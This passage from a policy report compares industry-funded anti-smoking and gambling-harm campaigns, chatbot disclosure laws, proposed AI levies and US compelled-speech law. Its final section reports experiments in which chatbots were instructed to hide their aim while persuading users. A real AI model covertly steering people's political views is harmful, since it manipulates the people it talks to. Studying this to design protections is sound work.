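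The advertisements passed this test because they were accurate and polite. Lorillard did not dispute that the documents in "Shredder" existed or that tobacco killed more than a thousand people a day, and the young people in the advertisements were usually friendly or offering to help. A true but rude advertisement might have been safe from the charge of vilification but not from that of personal attack, which the judges defined by its hostile manner.

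The judges did rule against the foundation on one point, holding that the states had bound it to the settlement's terms when they agreed to create it, so the companies could sue it for breaking them. The companies that paid for "truth" therefore could not approve or reject an advertisement, but they could go to court over it afterwards. The case lasted more than four years, and Chief Marketer's *'Truth' Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the dispute and funding cuts had both hampered the campaign. Court records cannot show which advertisements, if any, the foundation decided not to make while it waited for the ruling.

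It's less clear how many more people would have died under a ban on attacking the companies. The foundation relied on published research which found that exposing manipulative marketing worked best with rebellious teenagers. Slater describes two later experiments in California schools, with 1,667 and 2,194 pupils, in which advertisements criticising the industry had no statistically significant effect on intentions to smoke. In the second, true stories about the damage smoking had done to people cut intentions to smoke by 35%. The researchers thought criticism of the industry might have lost its effect because Californian teenagers had been seeing it for years. Each experiment also tested only a few examples of each theme, so the results may reflect the quality of those particular advertisements.

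The large payments ended on schedule in 2003. After that, the companies owed money for public education only in years when the firms in the settlement held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market, but rivals outside it had already taken more than 1%. Smaller payments continued until 2008. The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, continued the "truth" campaign with less money. In 2014 its researchers studied a new generation of teenagers and rebuilt the campaign around their interest in social causes, according to Truth Initiative's *3 lessons from the truth® campaign*.

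### California's tobacco tax

Ten years before the settlement, California used a cigarette tax instead. Proposition 99, which voters passed in November 1988, added 25 cents to the tax on a pack from January 1989 and earmarked the proceeds for health and anti-smoking education. The companies' only formal payment was this tax, which they could pass on to smokers. At first the measure produced more than $100 million a year for anti-tobacco projects, and a media campaign began in 1990. The campaign covered second-hand smoke, quitting and youth prevention, and its advertisements for young people mostly criticised the industry.

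*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, gives the best-known estimate of the programme's effect. It compares California with a "synthetic California", a weighted average of other states chosen so that its smoking followed the same path as California's before the tax. A simple comparison with other states would mislead, because Californians already smoked less. In 1988 cigarette sales were 90 packs per person in California and 114 in the average comparison state, and the gap had been growing for a decade.

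They began with 38 states, leaving out those that introduced large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more during the 1990s. A computer then chose a weight for each state. No weight could be negative, and they had to add up to 1. It picked the weights that best reproduced California's cigarette prices, income, share of young people, beer consumption and earlier cigarette sales. Only five states received any weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). The estimated effect in each year is then

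effect = California's sales per person − (0.334 × Utah's + 0.234 × Nevada's + 0.199 × Montana's + 0.164 × Colorado's + 0.069 × Connecticut's)

Cigarette sales in the synthetic state closely matched California's from 1970 to 1988, and then the two diverged. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the model predicted they would have without Proposition 99. From 1989 to 2000, the average reduction was almost 20 packs per person a year, or about 25%.

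To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states in the study, as if it had passed the measure in 1988. For each state, they divided the synthetic version's error after 1988 by its error before. California's ratio, about 130, was the largest of the 39. If every state were equally likely to have the largest ratio, the probability that it would be California is 1 in 39, or 0.026.

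This is good evidence that something in California cut smoking sharply, but not that advertising did. Proposition 99 raised the price of cigarettes, paid for the media campaign and prompted about 140 local laws requiring smoke-free restaurants between 1989 and 2000. In 1994 the state also banned smoking in enclosed workplaces. The method compares California with a place that had none of these measures, so it measures their combined effect. Separating their effects would require data from states that adopted one measure without the others.

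Timing may help separate the effects of the tax and the campaign, since the tax came a year before the advertisements and the media budget later fell. According to Abadie and colleagues, Fichtenberg and Glantz (2000) estimated that the programme sped up the fall in sales by 2.72 packs per person per year from 1989 to 1992, but by only 0.67 packs from 1993 to 1997, after cuts to the programme. This is consistent with the campaign having mattered, but also with the tax having caused most of its reduction in the first few years. Tobacco companies were also spending more on promotion in California, which could have slowed the decline regardless of the campaign.

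The cuts had political causes. Tobacco lobbyists spent ten times as much in California in 1991–92 as in 1985–86. In 1991 the legislature diverted a large part of the earmarked money to medical services that had little or nothing to do with tobacco. In 1992 Governor Pete Wilson halted the media campaign. The American Lung Association sued and won, and the campaign resumed by the end of the year with a smaller budget. Over the programme's first decade its funding ranged from $54 million to $140.7 million, depending largely on support from the governor and the legislature.

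The earmark did not stop politicians from taking the money, but it probably helped the charity get the campaign back, because opponents of the cut could point to what voters had approved. Their court case would have been much weaker if the money had come from an ordinary budget line.

Politicians can also influence what a campaign says, since an agency that fears for its budget has a reason to avoid provocative advertisements. Slater reports that legal and political pressure stopped several state anti-smoking campaigns, none of them controlled by a company, from criticising the industry at all. Florida's campaign, which began in 1998 and was also called "truth", at first attacked the companies but later had to change its message. In Arizona the pressure limited what the campaign could spend.

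### Federal user fees

The US Food and Drug Administration pays for its tobacco work, including the campaign "The Real Cost", with user fees. A 2009 law requires tobacco manufacturers and importers to pay these fees, mostly in proportion to market share. The companies have no vote on the advertisements, and the agency may spend the money only on regulating tobacco. The fees have totaled $712 million a year since 2019. Because the law fixes this total, the agency, unlike California, does not lose income when people smoke less, although inflation reduces the value of the money.

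In mass layoffs in April 2025, the US health department dismissed the staff of the Office on Smoking and Health, the part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that ran "Tips from Former Smokers" with ordinary government money. It also cut staff at the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco centre and removed the centre's director, even though industry fees paid for the centre's work. A group of states challenged the layoffs in court, and Congress or a later administration could also reverse them. But they show that a protected fee secures a programme's funding while leaving the administration in control of its staffing.

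### GambleAware and its donors

Britain relied on donations from gambling operators to fund work on gambling harm until 2025. Its licensing rules required operators to give something every year to research, education or treatment, but let them decide how much. Most of the money went to GambleAware, which began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust. By GambleAware's account, the industry gradually lost its seats on the board. Half the trustees were independent by late 2012, the charity appointed an independent chair in 2016, and by 2018 nobody on the board represented the industry. In 2020 the largest operators promised GambleAware £100 million over four years, which let it plan ahead for the first time.

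Critics still doubted GambleAware's independence, arguing that a charity funded by gambling companies would avoid research or campaigns that upset its donors. In February 2022 NHS England told GambleAware that it would stop jointly funding gambling clinics with the charity. Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025) reports that NHS England was worried about conflicts of interest. SBC News' *GambleAware defends legacy against inaccuracies of Select Committee* (2025) reports that witnesses repeated the criticism before a parliamentary committee in April 2025, and that the charity's chief executive, Zoë Osmond, replied that the committee had made "unsubstantiated claims". She said that the industry had no input at any stage of the research GambleAware commissioned.

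The campaign group Good Law Project had taken the matter to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The commission closed its case without criticism. According to GambleAware, the commission accepted that industry funding did not affect the charity's decisions and that the trustees had acted properly to protect its independence.

This is evidence against the charge that donors gave orders. But the regulator examined how the trustees ran the charity, and a charity that avoided certain subjects to keep its donors happy might leave no instruction for an investigator to find. GambleAware's public positions are better evidence on that point, because donors are unlikely to have asked for them. It had called for a compulsory levy since 2017, even though a levy threatened its own role. While it still depended on donations, it also drew on its research among children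 to recommend stricter advertising rules and a ban on gambling advertisements before the 9 p.m. watershed.

Although its work was independent, the charity still faced objections to its funding. Staff spent time defending it instead of doing other work, and it lost a partner through NHS England's decision. A body can therefore keep control of its messages and still lose some of its reach, because other organisations do not want to be associated with its funders. The alcohol charity Drinkaware had faced the same objection from local health chiefs.

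### The compulsory levy

Since April 2025, every licensed operator in Great Britain has had to pay a fixed share of its gross gambling yield, which is roughly customers' stakes minus their winnings. The Gambling Commission collects the payments. Online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops 0.5%, and smaller categories such as arcades and bingo halls 0.1% or 0.2%. The National Lottery is exempt.

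The first year raised just under £120 million. The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, said in June 2026 that this was more than double what the voluntary system had provided, according to the uncorrected transcript of the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry* (2026).

Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, so prevention receives about £36 million a year across England, Scotland and Wales. That equals only about 2% of the more than £1.5 billion the industry spends on its own advertising, and it has to pay for much more than advertisements. The levy makes prevention funding more reliable, but the industry can still advertise far more than any group warning about its products.

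The companies have no role in spending the levy. In England the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), a government health body, decides on prevention, and the Scottish and Welsh governments decide for their nations. Ministers set the overall direction. This removes the conflict of interest that troubled GambleAware's critics, but ministers have interests of their own. Baroness Twycross told the peers that she wanted the licensed gambling industry to grow while harm fell, and that the government had no plans to legislate on advertising. She was waiting for more evidence, some of it from a levy-funded research fellow in her own department. GambleAware could campaign for advertising limits that the government opposed, but a government office will find that harder, even if no minister interferes with its advertisements.

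The levy's income also depends on how much gamblers lose, so it would shrink if prevention cut gambling substantially. Dan Waugh of the consultancy Regulus Partners made a related point to SBC News (2026), warning that policies which suppress regulated gambling would undermine the levy.

### Gaps after GambleAware closed

GambleAware's trustees decided in July 2025 to close it, and it closed on 31 March 2026. It had stopped accepting industry money when the levy began, and it ran its last year on its reserves and on settlements that companies had paid to the regulator.

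On 30 March GambleAware's last chief executive, Anna Hargrave, wrote to a committee of MPs about the handover. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), she complained that the new system had no national strategy and nobody in overall charge, and that three bodies were now making decisions GambleAware had co-ordinated. She said some had ignored its offers of help or asked for help too late. GambleAware had distributed £8.3 million in its final year to keep services running while the new commissioners made their decisions. It had also transferred its website, brand and campaigns to OHID, whose long-term plans for them were uncertain, and closed a self-help app with more than 10,000 users.

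GambleAware says research found that people in Great Britain associated its brand with gambling addiction more than any other. It also reports that an independent evaluation linked its stigma campaign, "Let's Open Up About Gambling", to a 9% increase in contacts to the national helpline. A new government campaign would have to rebuild that brand recognition unless OHID keeps the GambleAware name.

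Hargrave was hardly neutral, since GambleAware had wanted to distribute the levy itself and the government gave the job to others. In March 2026 Baroness Twycross said in answer to a parliamentary question on the subject that the lead commissioners had consulted widely (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026)). But charities outside GambleAware had similar complaints. SBC News reported that month that organisations had received little notice of funding decisions, and that some had to consider winding down services as a result.

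One service that did close was TalkBanStop, which combined free software that blocks gambling sites, self-exclusion from every licensed British gambling site, and confidential support. Gamban, which makes the software, announced on 31 March that it was ending the programme because OHID would not fund a limited company. In November, however, OHID added Gamban and six other organisations to its grants list, according to Tupikova (2026), in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*. The provisional awards then totalled £39.7 million for 40 organisations over two years, including £2.71 million for Gamban and just over £4 million for GamCare, according to Evans (2026), in *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*.

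The money was available, but seven months passed between the end of TalkBanStop and the announcement of a grant to Gamban. These problems come mostly from the handover and may fade, but they were predictable, because the old system closed on a fixed date before the new one had decided whom to fund. SBC News reported that the government offered charities three-month grants to cover the transition, but Gamban waited more than twice that long.

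### Features that went with independence and steady money

| Scheme | Money | Who appoints the people in charge | Limits on the message | When money or support fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Legacy Foundation | About $1.7 billion from cigarette makers, mostly by 2003 | Associations of state officials | No vilification or personal attacks | It continued with a smaller budget |
| California's programme | 25 cents a pack, giving $54–140.7 million a year | The state government | No bar on criticising the industry | The governor halted the campaign in 1992, and a lawsuit restored it |
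| US user fees | $712 million a year from tobacco companies, for all tobacco regulation | The federal government | The agency decides | The fees continued, but the government cut staff in 2025 |
| GambleAware | Donations, including a £100 million pledge for 2020–24 | Trustees, none from the industry by 2018 | Donors had no say, according to the charity | It closed when the levy replaced donations |
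| British levy | 0.1% to 1.1% of yield, just under £120 million in the first year | The British, Scottish and Welsh governments | Companies have no say | No fall yet, but services had gaps in 2026 |

The most confrontational messages came from the foundation and from California, where the people in charge did not answer to the companies. Keeping companies off the board seems necessary for such messages, but it doesn't protect them from attack. California's campaign was attacked through politicians. The foundation was better protected because no governor could stop it, but the companies attacked it through a contract clause that let them sue. It survived because its advertisements were accurate.

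A legal right to the money also helped. The foundation was paid under a contract, and supporters of California's programme could go to court over the earmark. GambleAware had only promises, although the operators' four-year pledge gave it a steadier income than California's programme had in the early 1990s. How the sum is calculated also matters. California charged by the pack, and its cigarette sales per person more than halved in about a decade, so revenue per person at the original rate fell by the same proportion. A fixed sum avoids this if the law raises it with inflation and sets no early end date.

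These five schemes, which cover two products in two countries over almost 40 years, can't isolate a cause. The foundation had an independent board, a large budget and unusually good advertising together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the results of "truth". California's budget cuts are the closest thing to a test because funding changed within a single state, but the tax and the smoking bans were also changing smoking there. There is also no agreed measure of how independent a campaign is. The evidence is strongest on particular weaknesses. A governor stopped a campaign that voters had paid for, a company kept a foundation in court for four years, and a change of funder interrupted a service for gamblers.

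## What AI companies must say or pay for, and what has been proposed

The tobacco settlement and the British gambling levy made companies pay for messages that other people wrote. The main AI laws about informing users instead make companies display notices, often in words the companies choose.

### Notices on chatbots

California has regulated companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as AI systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts simple voice assistants, bots used only for customer service, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. The law requires five notices.

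| Who must see it | When | What it must convey |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | No set time | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| Users the company knows are minors | No set time | They are interacting with AI |
| Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours in a continuing conversation | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
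| Users who express suicidal thoughts | When they do so | Where to find crisis services, such as a suicide hotline |
| All users | Wherever they use the chatbot | Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors |

The law sets the content of each notice, but companies choose the exact wording. Only the last notice suggests a risk, and it does so without specifying the harm, so it is more like a film's age rating than a cancer label. The crisis referral may be the most useful of the five because it directs people to help when they need it. Break reminders protect only children whose age the company knows.

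An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to tell every user that the chatbot was not human, at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The final law limits the three-hour reminder to known minors and drops the rule on rewards. The published texts don't show who asked for these changes.

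Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and a state office will publish the figures. The data will show how often the notice appeared, but not how many people called a hotline.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is closer to California's earlier version. Companies must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours during it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic fake image, recording or video, must also disclose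 that it is artificial. The EU duties were originally due to start in August 2026. Like most of California's notices, these disclosures identify AI but do not warn people how it might harm them.

### Proposals to charge AI companies

Politicians and campaigners have proposed several taxes and levies on AI companies, mostly to make up for lost jobs.

| Proposal | Charge | What the money would pay for | Status |
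|---|---|---|---|
| California initiative on "public benefit" AI companies | 1% to 2% of California revenue | A new state commission | Its proponent withdrew it in February 2026 |
| California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act | Up to 0.5% of California revenue, with a $20 million cap | Another new state commission | Its proponent withdrew it in February 2026 |
| House bill by Jacobs, Casar and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Jobs in building, infrastructure and care | Introduced in 2026 |
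| Senator Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | A one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in shares | A public stake in the companies | Proposed |
| Senator Wyden's tax plan | A new excise tax and different tax treatment of data centres | Partly help for displaced workers | Proposed |
| Senator Kelly's "AI for America" | Contributions from leading AI companies, with no rate given | Retraining, unemployment pay and energy infrastructure | A 2025 plan, published without a bill |

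Alexander Oldham filed both California initiatives in December 2025. The first would have created a seven-member commission inside the state's justice department to review how AI companies with a declared public purpose kept their promises. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), the state's official cost estimate, put the expense at tens of millions of dollars a year, which the levy would generally have covered. A company with $1 billion in California revenue would have paid between $10 million and $20 million.

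Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* records that the state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 4 February 2026. Oldham needed 546,651 valid signatures to put it on the November ballot, but withdrew it after 22 days. He withdrew the other initiative the same day, according to Hackeling's state notice, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (2026).

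The second initiative, published as Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), had a lower rate but stronger protection against industry influence. Commissioners could not have held a senior job at a leading AI company in the previous three years, and could not have worked for one for five years after leaving. The governor, the attorney general and the legislature would have shared the appointments, and commissioners could have lost their posts only for misconduct or similar causes. The initiative would have kept the industry off the commission from the start, whereas GambleAware took more than a decade to remove the industry from its board.

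But the commission's fund was for "exclusive use in administering this Act", so it could not have paid for a public campaign unless a court counted that as administration. The companies could have met their duty to reduce harm by paying into "supporting funds", and one might have offered to fund warnings that way. However, each duty had to match a harm that the company's own systems caused and be roughly proportional to it, which would suit a warning about a known product fault better than one about a disaster that has not happened.

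The House bill in the table is the most specific federal proposal. Its rates of 2% and 3% apply while unemployment is 5% or lower and rise when unemployment does (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute "in some way". On $10 billion of revenue, that tax would raise $300 million, as much as cigarette makers paid the American Legacy Foundation for public education in each of its best-funded years.

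None of these plans, as described in their texts or press reports, sets money aside to tell the public about the risks of AI. Their sponsors mostly regard unemployment as the harm, so they would give the money to workers. Amodei's suggestion leaves the purpose open, and Wyden has committed only part of the revenue from his proposed tax.

Companies have already objected to the general idea. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* quotes an unnamed industry lobbyist who asked how anyone could quantify and tax "social destruction". The question is fair, though Britain avoided it by charging gambling companies a share of their revenue without first measuring the harm each one did. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, told Roll Call she preferred voluntary partnerships.

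A third California initiative, on child safety, came closer to combining company funding with independent information. As the measure stood in January 2026, it would have required providers of conversational AI to pay for a yearly independent audit, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). The state justice department would have published a summary of the findings and created public resources about each system's safety policies and parental controls, both at the state's expense.

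### What companies and the government offer by choice

The most widely seen voluntary message is probably the line beneath a chatbot's text box. ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, with advice to check important information. Unlike "drink responsibly", this message identifies a fault in the product, but it doesn't indicate how often the fault occurs or on which questions, and users must decide which information is important.

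AI companies also pay for education. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a $23 million training academy for teachers, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union runs the academy, so formally it resembles GambleAware, in that companies pay voluntarily and an outside body has control. But the donors also sell AI products to schools, and even an accurate course on using AI well can create customers. The academy would be worth auditing independently, as Petticrew and colleagues audited the alcohol industry's statements about cancer, to see whether it teaches risks as thoroughly as uses.

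Some AI executives have been much more open about danger than cigarette makers were. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the statement was aimed more at policymakers than customers, and it gave users no advice on what to do differently. Such a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is.

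Companies also publish longer accounts of risk, some of which the law requires. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish yearly safety frameworks explaining how they identify and reduce major risks. The companies write these documents themselves, and the likely readers are specialists.

The closest American proposal for a public campaign would use no industry money. In 2025 Senators Todd Young, Brian Schatz and Mike Rounds proposed the Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, which would have the Commerce Department inform Americans about AI. According to FedScoop's *With trust in AI flagging, senators want Commerce to lead education campaign*, the campaign would cover benefits and risks, including how to recognise deepfakes and chatbot-written text. Schatz mentioned fraud and scams. Young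 wanted people to learn how to "maximize the use" of AI, and Rounds described consumer education as a way to keep the United States ahead in developing and adopting it.

A campaign with those aims might help people avoid scams, but it would be poorly suited to advising them to use AI less. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, so it also has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than a company's.

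### When American law can make a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things. If a law dictates the content of a message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test.

Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which is roughly advertising and other information connected with a sale. The rule for compelled commercial messages comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. A court therefore has to decide whether the message is commercial. If it is, the government can require it on these conditions:

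- The message is purely factual and uncontroversial.
- It is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest, such as preventing deception.
- It is not unduly burdensome. A notice that left no room for the company's own message would fail.

Picture warnings on cigarette packs are the most disputed example. Congress ordered them in 2009, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule in 2020 with images that included smoke-damaged lungs and feet blackened by poor blood flow. Tobacco companies argued that such images were meant to shock people, not inform them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their free-speech argument. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the warnings were "both factual and uncontroversial", according to Fox News.

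The companies then won on other grounds. On 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept the rule on hold because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by requiring eleven warnings when Congress had written nine (Willett, 2026). In a separate case, a federal judge in Georgia struck the rule down because the FDA had not disclosed all the raw data behind it, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Georgia Judge Vacates FDA Graphic Cigarette Warning Rule*. The government has appealed that ruling, according to Mealey's *Government Says Vacatur Of Tobacco Graphic Warnings Rule Was Improper* (2026).

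So a warning can pass the free-speech test and still not appear 17 years after Congress ordered it. If a legislature writes the exact text, companies have fewer ways to challenge the agency that enforces it. But the text is then hard to update, which matters more for AI than for cigarettes because AI products change quickly.

### Labels on social media

Four states have passed laws requiring health warnings on social media, and NetChoice has sued over all of them. These cases are the best guide to how courts would treat a warning label on AI, because judges have more reason to compare chatbots with social media than with cigarettes.

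| State | Who sees the label, and when | Who writes it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Users who say they are under 18, after an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., then every 30 minutes | The platform, from peer-reviewed research or a state list of sources | A court blocked it in November 2025; the state appealed |
| Minnesota | Every user, at each sign-in | The state health department | On hold since 1 July 2026 |
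| California | Children and teenagers, periodically | The legislature | Due to start in 2027; NetChoice is suing |

New York's law concerns features that the state considers addictive. In November 2026, NetChoice asked a federal judge to strike it down, arguing that it compels companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

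California's social media label is a real harm warning. MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* gives the text, which attributes the warning to the Surgeon General. The label says social media may benefit some young users but is linked to "significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe for young users". The last phrase is cleverly drafted because it would be true of many products, and a company can disprove it only by producing evidence of safety.

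The Colorado ruling is the only one of the four that explains in detail why a label might fail in court. Eric Goldman, a law professor who regards such laws as censorship, summarises it in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (2025). The court decided that the label was not commercial speech, because it did more than propose a sale and made platforms give an opinion about children's health. It also found that carrying other companies' advertisements did not make everything on a platform commercial, and compared a curated feed to a newspaper's editorial page.

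Because of that decision, the court applied strict scrutiny, which required the state to show that no less restrictive measure would work. The court found at least two that would. Colorado could have offered platforms incentives to warn children voluntarily, or given children the information itself. By May 2026 the case was before the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, where 18 attorneys general from both parties backed the law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026).

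Minnesota argues the opposite in its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026). It says users give their data and attention in exchange for social media, so each sign-in is a transaction and the label is a warning at the point of sale. The state relies on a 2024 ruling that treated a suicide-prevention leaflet, which a Maryland county required gun shops to hand out, as commercial speech. It also cites a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in California, in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. That court treated a requirement that AI developers summarise their training data as a rule about commercial speech, because the information helps users decide whether to use a service.

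Minnesota's filing gives one side of a case that the two sides were still arguing in August. But its reasoning fits paid chatbots better than free social media feeds, because a monthly subscription is plainly a sale. A court might still compare a chatbot's answers to a newspaper's articles, as the Colorado court did with feeds.

If a court did accept that an AI warning was commercial, whether the government could require it would depend on its content. Nobody disputes the statement "You are talking to a machine", and displaying it costs almost nothing. A statement that a model gives wrong answers is also easy to defend, particularly with a measured error rate. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe is a prediction on which experts disagree, so a company could argue that it is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. That objection would be awkward if the company's own chief executive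 had signed a similar statement, but the signature would not be enough to defeat it. Cigarette warnings pass the test because the evidence about smoking is overwhelming. The rule therefore makes warnings about new or uncertain harms harder to compel than warnings about harms that science has already settled.

### Paying for somebody else's message

A levy that funds an independent campaign would avoid many of these problems. The company would not have to display or endorse anything, and nobody would mistake the message for its own. The Colorado court suggested that the state could inform children directly. NetChoice (2026) similarly argues in its case against Minnesota that a government with a view "must speak for itself". This argument supports public campaigns, but not making the industry pay for them.

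Forcing companies to pay for speech can still violate the First Amendment. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a charge on mushroom producers that paid mainly for advertisements promoting mushrooms. One producer wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better, and the court held that the government could not make it subsidise the opposite message. Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association*, the court upheld a similar charge on cattle that paid for beef advertisements, because the federal government controlled their message. That made the advertisements the government's own speech, and people have no general right to withhold taxes because they dislike what the government says.

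The tobacco companies R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard had already made this argument against California, complaining that the state's cigarette tax made them pay for advertisements that attacked them. A federal appeals court ruled for the state in 2004. By the same reasoning, a tax on AI companies to fund a state agency's campaign would probably be lawful, even if the advertisements criticised the companies by name.

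These rulings favour government control of the message, but much of the case for a levy is that the message should be independent. If a foundation chose its own words and no official could approve or reject them, its campaign might not count as government speech. A compulsory charge to support it would then look more like the mushroom scheme. Legislators could reduce the risk by making the campaign a small part of a wider system of AI regulation, because the court objected to a charge whose main purpose was speech. They could also put the tax into general revenue and fund the foundation separately, but the foundation would then lose the protection of an earmark.

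The American Legacy Foundation avoided the problem because its money came from a settlement that the cigarette makers had signed, so no law forced them to subsidise its speech. Lawsuits could put AI companies under similar pressure to settle. According to Minnesota's filing, a jury verdict against Meta in March 2026 led to a $375 million penalty for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. A settlement with AI companies could provide for an independent campaign that Congress might struggle to impose, but the companies would negotiate its terms, as the cigarette makers did when they obtained the ban on "vilification".

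## Which findings carry over to AI

Even an independent, well-funded campaign about AI would need messages that work. Researchers have begun to test warnings about AI in randomised experiments, so the evidence no longer comes only from cigarettes, alcohol and gambling. Most of these experiments concern one user in one conversation. There is much less evidence on messages about dangers to society as a whole.

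### "Check important info"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning beneath ChatGPT's text box on 186 medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the notice switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

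The odds ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, those limits give rates of about 8% and 32%, so the notice could have halved or doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments. The researchers suggest the students already trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to make much difference.

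Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that reminding people to verify a chatbot's advice had a small benefit on one of two tasks. The 400 American participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the chatbot's advice and could answer again. For one group, the advice ended with the reminder. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw the reminder stuck with their own answer 56% of the time when the advice was bad, compared with 44% for those who didn't. They followed good advice about as often (71% against 66%). When people had to guess the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the reminder did not significantly help them tell good advice from bad. It did not significantly improve accuracy on either task.

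With about 100 people per group and many comparisons, the result on the logic questions (*p* = 0.04) could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working, since people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unnecessary.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle wrong answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, this helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For example, a user who is warned that a chatbot often invents legal citations knows which part of an answer to check.

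### Disclosing that it is AI, and disclosing its purpose

Many laws and bills require companies to disclose that people are dealing with AI. A European Union requirement of this kind took effect on 2 August 2026. These disclosures do not seem to make people harder to persuade.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the message raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

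In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared that kind of label with a more informative one. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

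| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to one. Almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

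A warning can help even when it does not reveal what a particular chatbot is trying to do. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with chatbots instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. This reduced the change in their views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable extra benefit. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

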